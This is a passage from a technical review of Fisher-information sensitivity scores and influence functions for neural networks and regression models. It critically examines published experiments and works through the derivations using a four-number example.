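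The two scores had almost identical ROC curves, which plot recall (the share of outliers a detector catches) against the share of ordinary images it flags. FI had clearly better precision (the share of flagged images that are outliers) at a given recall. Precision can differ this much between similar ROC curves because only about 5% of the images were outliers. Suppose two detectors each catch 1,350 of the 2,700 training outliers, but one flags 1% of the ordinary images and the other 2%. Their ROC curves would be hard to tell apart at that point, but their precision would be 71% and 56%. Precision is more useful to someone who has to inspect every flagged image.

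Shu and Zhu did not include the plain loss in the comparison, and it would have done exactly as well as FI. The whole-image value $(1-P_y)/P_y$ equals $e^{L}-1$, where $L$ is the loss, so both scores put the images in the same order and produce the same curves. The experiment therefore found that the loss is a better guide to overlapping digits than the slope of the loss. This equivalence also means that FI has the weakness Cook found in large errors in 1977, which is that a training image can have a small loss because the model has adjusted to fit it.

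The same conversion works for their published FI values for CIFAR-10, this time measured on the network's predicted label. The table adds the confidence each value implies, $1/(1+\mathrm{FI})$.

| Percentile of FI | ResNet50, training | ResNet50, test | DenseNet121, training | DenseNet121, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.0029 (99.7%) | 0.031 (97.0%) | 0.0001 (99.99%) | 0.0018 (99.8%) |
| 90th | 0.023 (97.8%) | 0.343 (74.5%) | 0.0018 (99.8%) | 0.097 (91.2%) |
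| 95th | 0.064 (94.0%) | 0.678 (59.6%) | 0.0078 (99.2%) | 0.352 (74.0%) |
| 99th | 0.316 (76.0%) | 1.215 (45.1%) | 0.099 (91.0%) | 0.951 (51.3%) |
| Highest | 2.160 (31.6%) | 3.579 (21.8%) | 2.533 (28.3%) | 2.215 (31.1%) |

All of these values are possible, since the most probable of ten classes must have a probability of at least 10%, so FI cannot exceed 9. Read as confidence, the values show the familiar result that both networks are more confident about images they trained on than about new ones, and that DenseNet121 is more confident than ResNet50.

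Shu and Zhu recommended choosing a network whose FI is small and similar on both sets, and preferred DenseNet121 partly for this reason. This advice is risky because it amounts to choosing the more confident network. DenseNet121 misclassified 884 of the 10,000 test images, but only 500 images had an FI above 0.352. It therefore made at least 384 of its mistakes with more than 74% confidence, and their low FI would have made them look stable. Its higher test accuracy, 91.2% against 88.7%, is a better reason to prefer it.

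They also perturbed the weights instead of the image. The FI values for all the weights looked much like those for the images, and the values for single layers followed a stable pattern, so they concluded that neither architecture seemed to need modifying. But this comparison would not reveal a fragile layer, because a layer's FI, like an image's, usually reflects only confidence.

### Pixels

Shu and Zhu mapped single-pixel FI for the test images with the largest FI under DenseNet121, a dog misclassified as a bird and a 1 misclassified as a 7. The high values lay mostly in or around the object. When they scored squares 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide instead of single pixels, the high-scoring areas grew, as the definition of FI guarantees.

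They then changed the highest-scoring pixel in each of two images that ResNet50 had classified correctly, and both predictions flipped. The network classified an 8 as a 3 with 70% confidence and a truck as a ship with 59%. Both predictions had been close before the change. The network had given the first image 50.75% for 8 and 49.15% for 3, and the second 50.0% for truck and 42.4% for ship.

The two pixels scored 0.968 for the 8 and 0.988 for the truck, within the confidence bounds of 0.970 and 1.00. But the near-maximum score for the 8 is weak evidence that its pixel is unusual. With 99.9% of the probability on two digits, almost any pixel that shifts the balance between them will score close to 0.97, however weak its effect. The published examples don't include changes to a random pixel or the one with the steepest slope, which would have shown whether the pixel found with FI was unusual.

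Dai and colleagues did make that comparison, on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They masked the ten highest-scoring pixels in each picture and measured accuracy on four categories of MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. They compared the score with random pixel selection, the Jacobian norm and a saliency map, which combines the slopes of the chosen and the rejected answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four categories.

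| Pixels masked | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 93% | 93% |
| Random | 73% | 92% | 93% |
| Highest saliency | 70% | 77% | 79% |
| Highest Jacobian norm | 69% | 76% | 78% |
| Highest FI | 45% | 74% | 76% |

Masking random pixels did almost nothing, while the two newer models lost 14 to 19 points when ten pixels chosen by any of the three scores were masked, so gradients do find fragile places in a picture. The evidence for preferring FI to the simpler scores comes mainly from Qwen-VL, where it leads the Jacobian norm by 24 points. On the newer models it leads by about 2 points, and the paper gives no error bars.

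Seven of the 20 accuracies are identical to three decimals for the two newer models (3B and 7B), including all four for unmasked pictures. Models of different sizes are unlikely to agree so exactly, so some of these values may be copying errors.

A more basic doubt is whether the pixel map in the 2025 preprint by Dai and colleagues shows FI at all, since it reaches 4.9 where the bound is 0.39. Qwen-VL gave "bat star" 72% and "kelp" 28%, so option probabilities that did not add up to one are unlikely to explain the excess. With virtually all the probability on two answers, FI should also be nearly the same at every pixel, but the map is highest around the starfish and the kelp.

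The final version, published in March 2026, does not resolve this. It still has a map for the same question but omits the values. It defines the classes for multiple-choice questions as the letters A to D, with probabilities that sum to one, so the bound applies. The cause could still be division by a near-zero singular value, or adding up pixel values within a patch, because that sum can exceed the bound even though the patch's own FI cannot. The preprint says the test masked ten patches, but the final version says ten pixels. Until someone reruns the code, the masking results are evidence only for the score the software computed, which may not be the FI in the formula.

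The same doubt applies to their finding that instructions change pixel sensitivity. In one example, telling the model to consider every detail raised the pixel scores, and telling it to focus on the main objects lowered them. An instruction that makes the model less sure of its answer raises the FI bound for every pixel, so the scores could rise without any pixel gaining influence. Reporting the model's confidence under each instruction would have distinguished between the two explanations.

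### Words and prompts

For text, Dai and colleagues altered the 0.1% of embedding numbers that each score ranked highest, then tested the models on four subjects from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 77% to 61% with FI and 62% with the Jacobian norm, while the same number of random changes left it at 76%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 82% to 74% with FI and 75% with the Jacobian norm. As with pixels, both scores identify fragile numbers, and the choice between them matters little. The third model, Pythia-1B, adds almost no evidence because its original accuracy of 29% was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

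FI did the most damage in every column of the final paper's pixel and embedding tables. In the preprint, however, the Jacobian norm did more damage than FI in a fifth MMBench category, and a rival beat FI in three of twelve tests on smaller Pythia models. The final paper omits that category and all twelve tests on the smaller models, including the nine that FI won.

These tests move embeddings to points that correspond to no word. Cavanagh and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use: how much a chatbot's reply changes when a customer phrases a request slightly differently. They wrote messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, selected 200, and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with a close neighbour in embedding space. That gave 10,200 prompts for each of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2-small.

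They then compared every pair of prompts within each message's family, 255,000 pairs per model. For each pair, they measured the actual change in the probabilities of the reply's first token, using the KL divergence averaged over both directions, and checked how well each distance ranked the pairs by that change. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last two columns use only pairs of an original message and one of its edits.

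| Distance | Qwen3, all pairs | GPT-2, all pairs | Qwen3, original to edit | GPT-2, original to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher, one-point | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher, two-point | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fisher, path-integrated | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The correlation on Qwen3 did rise from 0.21 to 0.84, but the experiment's design weakened the Euclidean baseline. The replacements were all close neighbours of the original token, so they lay at nearly the same distance from it, and Euclidean distance could barely distinguish them. The high path-integrated correlation is better evidence for the Fisher metric than the size of the rise. It reached 0.87 on a subset of 40 families when the researchers divided the path into ten segments instead of five.

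Only the one-point distance could save computation, by predicting which edits will be disruptive before anyone runs them. On GPT-2, an average of 1.39 of the five edits it ranked highest were among the five most disruptive, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. On Qwen3 the average was only 0.77, and the one-point distance correlated with disruption no better than Euclidean distance did. It also does not account for the rise in the metric between the two words, which peaks near the midpoint at about 1.6 times the value at the ends for Qwen3 and 4 times for GPT-2.

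In one message, a customer writes that someone stole their card and asks the bank to shut it down. Replacing "you" with "Vous" makes Qwen3 answer entirely in French, because the system prompt includes an instruction to use the customer's language. This edit was the most disruptive of the 50. It ranked second by path-integrated distance, 26th by one-point distance and 32nd by Euclidean distance.

On both models, changing function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, was generally the most disruptive kind of edit, and changing word endings was the least disruptive. Anyone who writes tests for a chatbot can use this result without doing any geometry. However, both models are tiny by current standards, and the study looked only at single-token edits and the first token of the reply.

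*GIF* (2026) applies the same Fisher information matrix to longer pieces of text. It measures how much a span of a prompt, such as an instruction an attacker has planted in an agent's input, can change the next token's probabilities.

### Weights

Dai and colleagues report that a Qwen model with seven billion parameters kept nearly all its accuracy on MMLU geography questions when they set a random 5% of its weights to zero. When they instead zeroed the 1% with the highest average FI, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

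The effect was smaller when models had to write answers to open-ended instructions. The table shows how often Llama2-13B's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's, after correcting for length. The intact model won 43% of the time.

| Weights zeroed | Highest FI | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38% | 41% |
| 8% | 29% | 34% |
| 10% | 9% | 42% |
| 12% | 1% | 8% |

The gap is small at 6% and very large at 10%. But the results for random removal are odd, since the model did better with 10% of its weights removed than with 8%, then collapsed at 12%. Quoting the 10% row alone would greatly overstate how reliable the contrast is. On Llama3-8B, removing the 6% of weights with the highest FI left a slightly higher win rate than random removal, 40% against 38%.

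These experiments show that a model depends far more on some weights than on others. It is less clear that FI is a good way to find those weights, because the experiments compared it only with random choice. A natural comparison would be SNIP, which multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. This gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss changes when the weight is set to zero. The team tested SNIP on embeddings, where it did less damage than FI, but did not test it on weights. A fairer random baseline would draw as many weights from each layer as FI does, because FI's high scores may cluster in layers that are easy to break.

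They also tried using FI in model merging, which combines the weights of two specialised models into one. They merged a mathematics model and a medical model, both derived from Qwen2.5-7B, while preserving each model's highest-FI weights. This raised average accuracy on mathematics and health questions from 52.4% to 53.3% for plain averaging and from 58.1% to 59.5% for TIES, a method that trims small changes before merging. With a third method, task arithmetic, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 58.6%. Every merged model scored well below the specialists, which reached 61.6% on mathematics and 72.4% on health.

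A gain of about one point on one pair of models is weak evidence, especially because the protected versions had an extra setting to tune, the share of weights to protect. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size would have been an easy control.

Comparing layers requires a score that keeps the slope. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) uses the diagonal of the Fisher matrix over the weights to compare the sensitivity of a language model's layers. It then chooses which layers to fine-tune using the similarity between each layer's input and output, which takes less compute because it needs only forward passes. As with the Jacobian norm, part of any difference between layers comes from how their weights are scaled.

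### Inside the model

The perturbation can also be a change to a model's internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) perturbed these representations to look for directions that carry meaning rather than phrasing. They used 1,800 sentences, each with 10 paraphrases and 64 variants that had a different meaning. For example, replacing "doctor" with "physician" produces a paraphrase, while replacing it with "nurse" changes the meaning.

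For each sentence they computed the Fisher matrix with respect to the representation, averaged it separately over the paraphrases ($F_{\text{sp}}$) and the changed meanings ($F_{\text{sc}}$), and looked for directions $v$ that make this ratio large:

$$\frac{v^\top F_{\text{sc}}\,v}{v^\top (F_{\text{sp}}+\epsilon I)\,v}$$

A direction scores highly if moving along it changes the model's output a lot near sentences whose meaning has been changed but little near paraphrases. The term $\epsilon I$ is damping. The main rival method uses the same kind of ratio but measures how far the representations move instead of how much the output changes.

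How far a representation moves can be a misleading guide to how much the output changes. Tanvir and Zhong paired paraphrases with changes of meaning that moved the representation about as far. In 24% of the pairs for Mistral, the change of meaning affected the output at least twice as much as the paraphrase did. The share was 6% for Llama 3, so how reliable distance is depends heavily on the model.

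Next, they used 16 directions to replace part of a sentence's representation with the corresponding part from a held-out variant. They calculated the ratio of the output change when the variant had a different meaning to the change when it was a paraphrase. Averaged over depth, this ratio was 19% to 44% higher for the Fisher directions than for the rival method's in seven language models, and 61% to 87% higher in three vision models. This advantage is partly true by construction, because the method picks directions for their effect on the output, which is also what the test measures.

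A retrieval test avoids that circularity because it uses only distances between representations. It measures how often a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to any of five sentences with different meanings. Averaged over the seven language models, the paraphrase was nearest 88.5% of the time with the 16 Fisher directions, 79.1% with the rival's, 80.3% with 16 random ones and 87.3% with the full representation. The Fisher directions therefore compress the relevant information very well, but they improve on the full representation by only about one point in this test.

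## Computing how an output responds to a changed training example

Unlike a changed input, a changed training example alters the trained weights. Estimating its effect on an output therefore requires estimating how the weights change, and then how that change affects the output. Both steps are approximate, and their errors can have opposite signs.

The mean of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, is enough to show this. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its loss on a number $z$ is

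$$L(z,\theta) = \tfrac12 (z-\theta)^2$$

The average loss is lowest at the mean, $\hat\theta = 4$. Retraining without one of the numbers only requires averaging the rest, so each estimate is easy to compare with the exact result.

### From a small weight to a shift in the parameters

Give an example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters are then

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\left[\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\right]$$

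The gradient of this new objective is zero at its lowest point:

$$\nabla \bar L(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

All gradients here are with respect to $\theta$ unless a subscript shows otherwise. Since the equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, the derivative of its left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too:

$$\left[\nabla^2 \bar L + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z)\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

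At $\epsilon = 0$ the bracket is just the Hessian $H$, and solving for the derivative gives the influence function:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss on $z$ fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights towards a better fit to $z$. The inverse Hessian makes that movement smaller in directions where the loss over the whole training set curves more sharply.

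Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated shift is

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

For the number 10, the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$. The Hessian, which here is the second derivative of the average loss, is 1. Removing 10 should therefore move the mean by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, is actually 2, so the true shift is $-2$.

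The missing quarter comes from the term $\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z)$, which disappeared when $\epsilon$ was set to zero. The number 10 raises the mean and also contributes a quarter of the loss's curvature. Deleting it reduces the curvature, which lets the mean move further, but the formula still uses the curvature from all four numbers. The exact path is $\hat\theta(\epsilon) = (4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, and its slope rises from 6 at $\epsilon = 0$ to 10.7 at $\epsilon = -1/4$.

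### From the parameters to the query's loss

The chain rule turns the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on a query $q$:

$$\mathcal I(z,q) = \left.\frac{dL(q,\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The influence $\mathcal I$ is positive if $z$ is harmful to the query, meaning that extra weight on $z$ raises the query's loss, and negative if $z$ is helpful. The estimated effect of deleting $z$ has the opposite sign, $-\mathcal I/n$. Koh and Liang use this convention, and so do Zhu and Cangelosi, but some other papers define influence as the effect of removal, which reverses every sign. Computing an example's influence on its own loss is an easy way to check a program's signs. With a positive definite Hessian and the convention used here, this influence is never positive, because extra weight on an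 example never worsens the fit to it.

If the query is the number 2, its loss at the current mean is $\tfrac12(2-4)^2 = 2$ and its gradient is $4-2 = 2$. The influence of 10 is $-(2)(1)(-6) = 12$, so 10 is harmful, as expected of a number that pulls the mean away from 2. Deleting it would change the loss by an estimated $-12/4 = -3$.

"Helpful" and "harmful" always refer to a particular query, and they don't simply follow the labels. For a logistic regression with two classes, coded $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the formula becomes

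$$\mathcal I(z,q) = -\,y_q\,y\,(1-p_q)(1-p_z)\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x$$

where $p_q$ and $p_z$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels of the query and the training example. An example that the model already fits with near certainty has almost no influence, because $1-p_z$ is close to zero. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, with more weight on directions in which the training data vary little.

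Koh and Liang tested each factor's contribution on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, using a 7 as the query. Without the factor $1-p_z$, they overestimated the influence of many training images. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is never negative either. The full formula showed that many of the 7s were harmful. The model treats those 7s as very different from the query, and training on them lowers the probability it assigns to the query being a 7.

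### Altering an example instead of removing it

Changing a training input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ moves the weight $1/n$ from the old version of the example to the new one. Write $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradients of the two versions' losses with respect to the weights. The two influence functions then combine into

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac1n H^{-1}\left(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}\right)$$

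If the input is continuous and $\delta$ is small, the difference between the gradients is approximately a matrix of mixed derivatives times $\delta$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac1n H^{-1}\left[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\delta$$

Each entry of this matrix shows how the example's pull on one weight changes as one input value changes. Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the sensitivity of the query's loss to every value in the training input:

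$$-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

In the example, changing 10 to 9 changes the gradient from $-6$ to $-5$. The estimated shift is $-\tfrac14(-5+6) = -0.25$, which is exact, since the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 9 is 3.75. Both formulas agree because the mixed derivative is $-1$ everywhere. Changing 10 to 2 also gives the correct shift, $-2$, because there are still four numbers and each contributes the same curvature as before. In most models the curvature depends on the inputs, so the estimate for a large change is no longer exact.

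These formulas contain two slips in Koh and Liang's paper. One line has a minus sign where the shift should be $+1/n$ times the difference between the influence functions, and copying it would move the mean up by 0.25. The definition of the loss sensitivity also leaves out the factor $1/n$, which a later section includes. That omission doesn't affect rankings.

The mixed-derivative formula can show which feature of a training example is responsible for an error. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from a training set of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The learned weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a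 patient as a child. But for a misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The mixed derivatives showed that the child feature accounted for much of that influence.

### Errors in the parameters and in the loss

The estimated change in the query's loss from deleting the training example 10 was $-3$. This is impossible because the loss starts at 2 and cannot fall below zero. Retraining without 10 moves the mean to 2, which fits the query perfectly, so the true change is $-2$.

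The table separates the two approximations. The rows use the estimated and the true shift of the mean, and the columns give the loss change calculated from the slope at $\theta=4$ and from the loss function itself.

| Shift of the mean | Loss change from the slope | Loss change computed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated, $-1.5$ | $-3$ | $-1.875$ |
| True, $-2$ | $-4$ | $-2$ |

The estimated shift is too small, which by itself would make the estimated drop in loss too small. But using the slope overstates the drop, because the loss curve flattens as the mean approaches 2. These errors partly cancel, so correcting only the shift makes the estimate worse, changing it from $-3$ to $-4$.

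When a deletion raises the loss on a query, both errors make the estimate too small. Deleting 10 raises the loss on 10 itself from 18 to 32, an increase of 14, but the estimate is only $(-6)(-1.5) = 9$. The estimated shift is again too small, and this time the loss curve gets steeper as the parameter moves, which the linear estimate leaves out.

An analyst can remove the error in the loss by adding the estimated shift to the weights and running the query through the shifted model, which gives the $-1.875$ in the table. The extra forward pass for each deletion is rarely useful for a single example in a large dataset, because the shift is proportional to $1/n$ and the effect of the neglected curvature is proportional to $1/n^2$. The curvature matters more when many examples are removed at once.

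### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the model has converged (so the gradient is zero), that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change is small enough for linear extrapolation from $\epsilon=0$ to $\epsilon=-1/n$ to be accurate. Neural networks generally violate the first two assumptions, and a single influential example can violate the third in any model.

Koh and Liang show that stopping training early, near a minimum, causes limited error in influence estimates. If the average gradient at the stopping point is $g$ instead of zero, finishing the training would add roughly the same shift, $-H^{-1}g$, whichever example the analyst reweights. If training on the four numbers had stopped at 5, finishing it would move the mean by $-1$ whether or not 10 is deleted, and the influence formula adds $-1.25$ for deleting 10. This change is smaller in size than the $-1.5$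 estimated at the true minimum, because 5 is closer to 10 than 4 is.

The Hessian has no inverse if different weights can produce the same model. Suppose two parameters $a$ and $b$ represent the mean as $a+b$. The data determine only their sum, so any split of the shift between $a$ and $b$ after a deletion fits equally well. Large networks have many such flat directions, in which the weights can change without changing the loss. If the weights are not at a minimum, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions, and the inverse Hessian then moves the weights the wrong way along them.

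Damping larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes the estimate. In the original one-parameter model, damping of 0.5 raises the curvature from 1 to 1.5 and shrinks the estimated shift from $-1.5$ to $-1$.

More fundamentally, a network may have no well-defined $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ to differentiate. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) points out that the classical argument uses strict convexity to guarantee one best set of parameters for each $\epsilon$. Without strict convexity, the paper shows only that, roughly, a zero-gradient point moves smoothly to a nearby one as $\epsilon$ changes. Actual retraining may end far from that point. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that the random starting weights can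 affect the result of retraining more than the data change does.

The earlier work is *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), which asked what the usual calculation on a neural network actually estimates. Its answer is the **proximal Bregman response function**. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at which training stopped. Under the sign convention used here, the response function gives the weights that minimise

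$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved. It is the loss at the new output minus the value that a straight-line extension from the old output would predict. For ordinary losses it is never negative, and it is zero at $\theta^s$. With $\epsilon=0$, the weights therefore stay at $\theta^s$ whether or not training had converged. Differentiating as before gives

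$$-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

Here $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for ordinary classifiers equals the Fisher matrix over the weights. *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasises that this formula, usually presented as an approximation to the classical one, is exact for the new objective. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation for language models.

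An influence score for a network therefore estimates how the finished model would change if it had to fit $z$ slightly better or worse while keeping its weights and its other outputs nearly the same. It does not estimate how the model would have turned out if $z$ had never been in the training data. The damping $\lambda$ is part of the definition of what the score estimates, so a report of the scores should state its value. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly on trained networks for these reasons.

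The loss also has to be smooth. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss is two straight lines that meet at a corner. The hinge's second derivative contains no information about how close an example is to the corner, so the formula greatly overestimated the effects of deleting examples. When they kept the trained weights but calculated influence with a smooth approximation of the hinge, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

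### Groups of examples

The estimated effect on the weights of deleting a group of examples is the sum of the estimated effects of deleting each one, because the same inverse Hessian multiplies every gradient. True effects don't add up this way, because the effect of deleting one example depends on which others remain. Deleting 3 alone from the four numbers raises the mean from 4 to 4.33, but deleting it after 10 has been deleted lowers the mean from 2 to 1.5. The estimates for deleting 3 and 10 are $+0.25$ and $-1.5$, which add up to $-1.25$, half the true shift of $-2.5$.

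A **Newton step** accounts for the lost curvature by recomputing the Hessian without the deleted group $T$:

$$\hat\theta_{-T} - \hat\theta \approx \Big[\sum_{i\notin T}\nabla^2 L(z_i,\hat\theta)\Big]^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

Removing 3 and 10 leaves a curvature of 2, and their gradients sum to $-5$, so the Newton step gives exactly $-2.5$. The step is exact for any quadratic loss because the curvature is the same at every $\theta$. However, each new group requires computing a new inverse.

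In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters for logistic regression. They removed 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They designed most of the groups to be difficult, for example by choosing examples from the same cluster or with similar influence on one test example. The summed estimates were often far from the true effects in size, but the two ranked the groups similarly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Newton steps were much closer in size on most of the datasets where they were tested.

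The sums usually underestimated the effects, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. The four-number example suggests that when the loss falls, using the slope overestimates the change, and this error can outweigh the underestimate of the shift.

The estimates also ranked some naturally occurring groups well. Koh and colleagues grouped 392,702 sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, and the groups' estimated effects on test loss had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with their actual effects. But good rankings are not guaranteed. On synthetic data, they constructed groups for which the summed estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

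Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) found much less reliable rankings in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, which tested groups of very similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks. The rank correlation of the ordinary sum was high on MNIST but near zero on the hardest combinations. The 2019 results for logistic regression therefore may not apply to networks.

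Heo and colleagues keep the summed estimate of the parameter shift, $\Delta$, and correct the error in the loss by adding its curvature:

$$\nabla L(q)^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_q\,\Delta$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. Expanding the second term gives a contribution from each pair of examples in the group. A pair that pushes the model in similar directions adds to the predicted loss, and a pair that pushes in opposite directions subtracts from it. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples are partly redundant when they have the same label and reinforce each other when their labels differ.

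When 3 and 10 are deleted, the ordinary estimate of the change in loss on the query 2 is $-2.5$. The extra term changes the estimate to $-1.72$, close to the true value of $-1.875$. The estimator with this term had the highest rank correlation in all six experiments, up to 0.67 above that of the ordinary sum. Basu and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020 that refines the parameter shift instead, but it was unstable in the same tests. Heo and colleagues attribute the instability to the path $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$, which need not be smooth in a neural network.

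### Rescaled influence functions

The parameter shift still needs a correction that takes less computation than a separate Newton step for every group of deleted examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) calculates a Newton step for each example individually and adds the results. This accounts for the curvature each example contributes but ignores how the deletions interact.

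For linear and logistic regression, the correction is a single number per example. One example contributes $c\,xx^\top$ to the total Hessian $nH$, where $c=1$ for squared error and $c=p(1-p)$ for two-class logistic regression with predicted probability $p$. The Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting a slightly changed matrix gives

$$(nH-c\,xx^\top)^{-1}x = \frac{(nH)^{-1}x}{1-h}, \qquad h = \frac{c}{n}\,x^\top H^{-1}x$$

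The corrected shift is the ordinary estimate divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, which also appears in Cook's distance. In the four-number example, each number has a leverage of $1/4$, so the corrected estimate for deleting 10 is $-1.5/0.75 = -2$, which is exact. For logistic regression, the corrected estimate is still approximate, because the curvature depends on the predicted probabilities, which change as the weights move.

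Leverage also explains why ordinary estimates are too small when a model has many parameters for its number of examples. In a regression with $d$ parameters and no penalty on large weights, the leverages add up to $d$, so their average is $d/n$. With 784 pixels and 55,000 images, the average is about 0.014 and the correction makes little difference. With half as many parameters as examples, the average is 0.5 and the ordinary estimate for a typical example is half of what it should be, because each example supplies much of the curvature of the loss in its own direction and removing the example removes that curvature.

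Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five two-class problems with images, emails and sounds. They trained logistic regressions with 512 to 3,294 features on 1,600 to 9,600 examples, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. They plot predicted against actual effects but give no summary number for the gain. In nearly every plot, the rescaled estimates and the Newton steps lie close to the line of perfect prediction, while the ordinary estimates are usually too small. The rescaled and ordinary estimates converge when examples greatly outnumber parameters or when a strong penalty keeps the weights from changing much.

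The correction can change the order of the scores as well as their size. If all examples have similar leverage, dividing by $1-h$ leaves the ranking nearly the same, which helps explain why Koh and colleagues found such high rank correlations. In classifying cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates put the groups in the wrong order, but the rescaled ones remained accurate. In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabeled test image to the training data. The ordinary formula tended to underestimate how much this image had changed its own prediction, and the rescaled one came much closer.

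In a second paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. For a random group of $k$ deleted examples, with $k$ and $d$ both much smaller than $\sqrt n$, the Newton step's error grows like $kd/n^2$. The difference between the Newton step and the ordinary influence-function estimate is larger than this error by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 parameters for every deleted example, this factor is about 10.

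That analysis also shows where single-example corrections fall short. Deleting a large random group removes about $k/n$ of the total curvature, whereas each correction accounts for the loss of just one example. The paper therefore multiplies the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$ and calls the result a doubly rescaled influence function. On 65,536 synthetic examples and on a set of film reviews, this was much more accurate than the ordinary and rescaled versions, especially for larger groups. It is a correction for large datasets, however, and it overshoots with only four numbers:

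| Deleted | True shift of the mean | Ordinary | Rescaled | Doubly rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $-2$ | $-1.5$ | $-2$ | $-2.67$ |
| 3 | $+0.33$ | $+0.25$ | $+0.33$ | $+0.44$ |
| 3 and 10 | $-2.5$ | $-1.25$ | $-1.67$ | $-3.33$ |

The overshoot occurs because $1/(1-h)$ and $n/(n-k)$ both correct for the same missing curvature. When $n$ is large and $k$ is 1, the extra factor, $n/(n-k)$, is almost exactly 1.

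Rescaling corrects little of the error when the deleted examples are duplicates. Koh and colleagues show that when a model of this kind is trained on $k$ identical copies of an example, deleting them all makes the Newton step $1/(1-kh)$ times the ordinary sum, where $h$ is the leverage of each copy. Ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each have a true effect of about ten times that sum, but rescaling raises it by only 10%, because each copy's correction is calculated with the other nine still in the training data. The guarantee in *Rescaled Influence Functions* excludes this case by requiring different examples to have little overlap. An analyst who suspects duplicates should calculate one Newton step for the whole group.

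Rubinstein and Hopkins ran all these tests on logistic regression, in several cases using features from a frozen network. Rescaling a full network's scores would correct for leverage, but it would not make the network converge or give its loss a single minimum.

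## Making the calculation feasible for large networks

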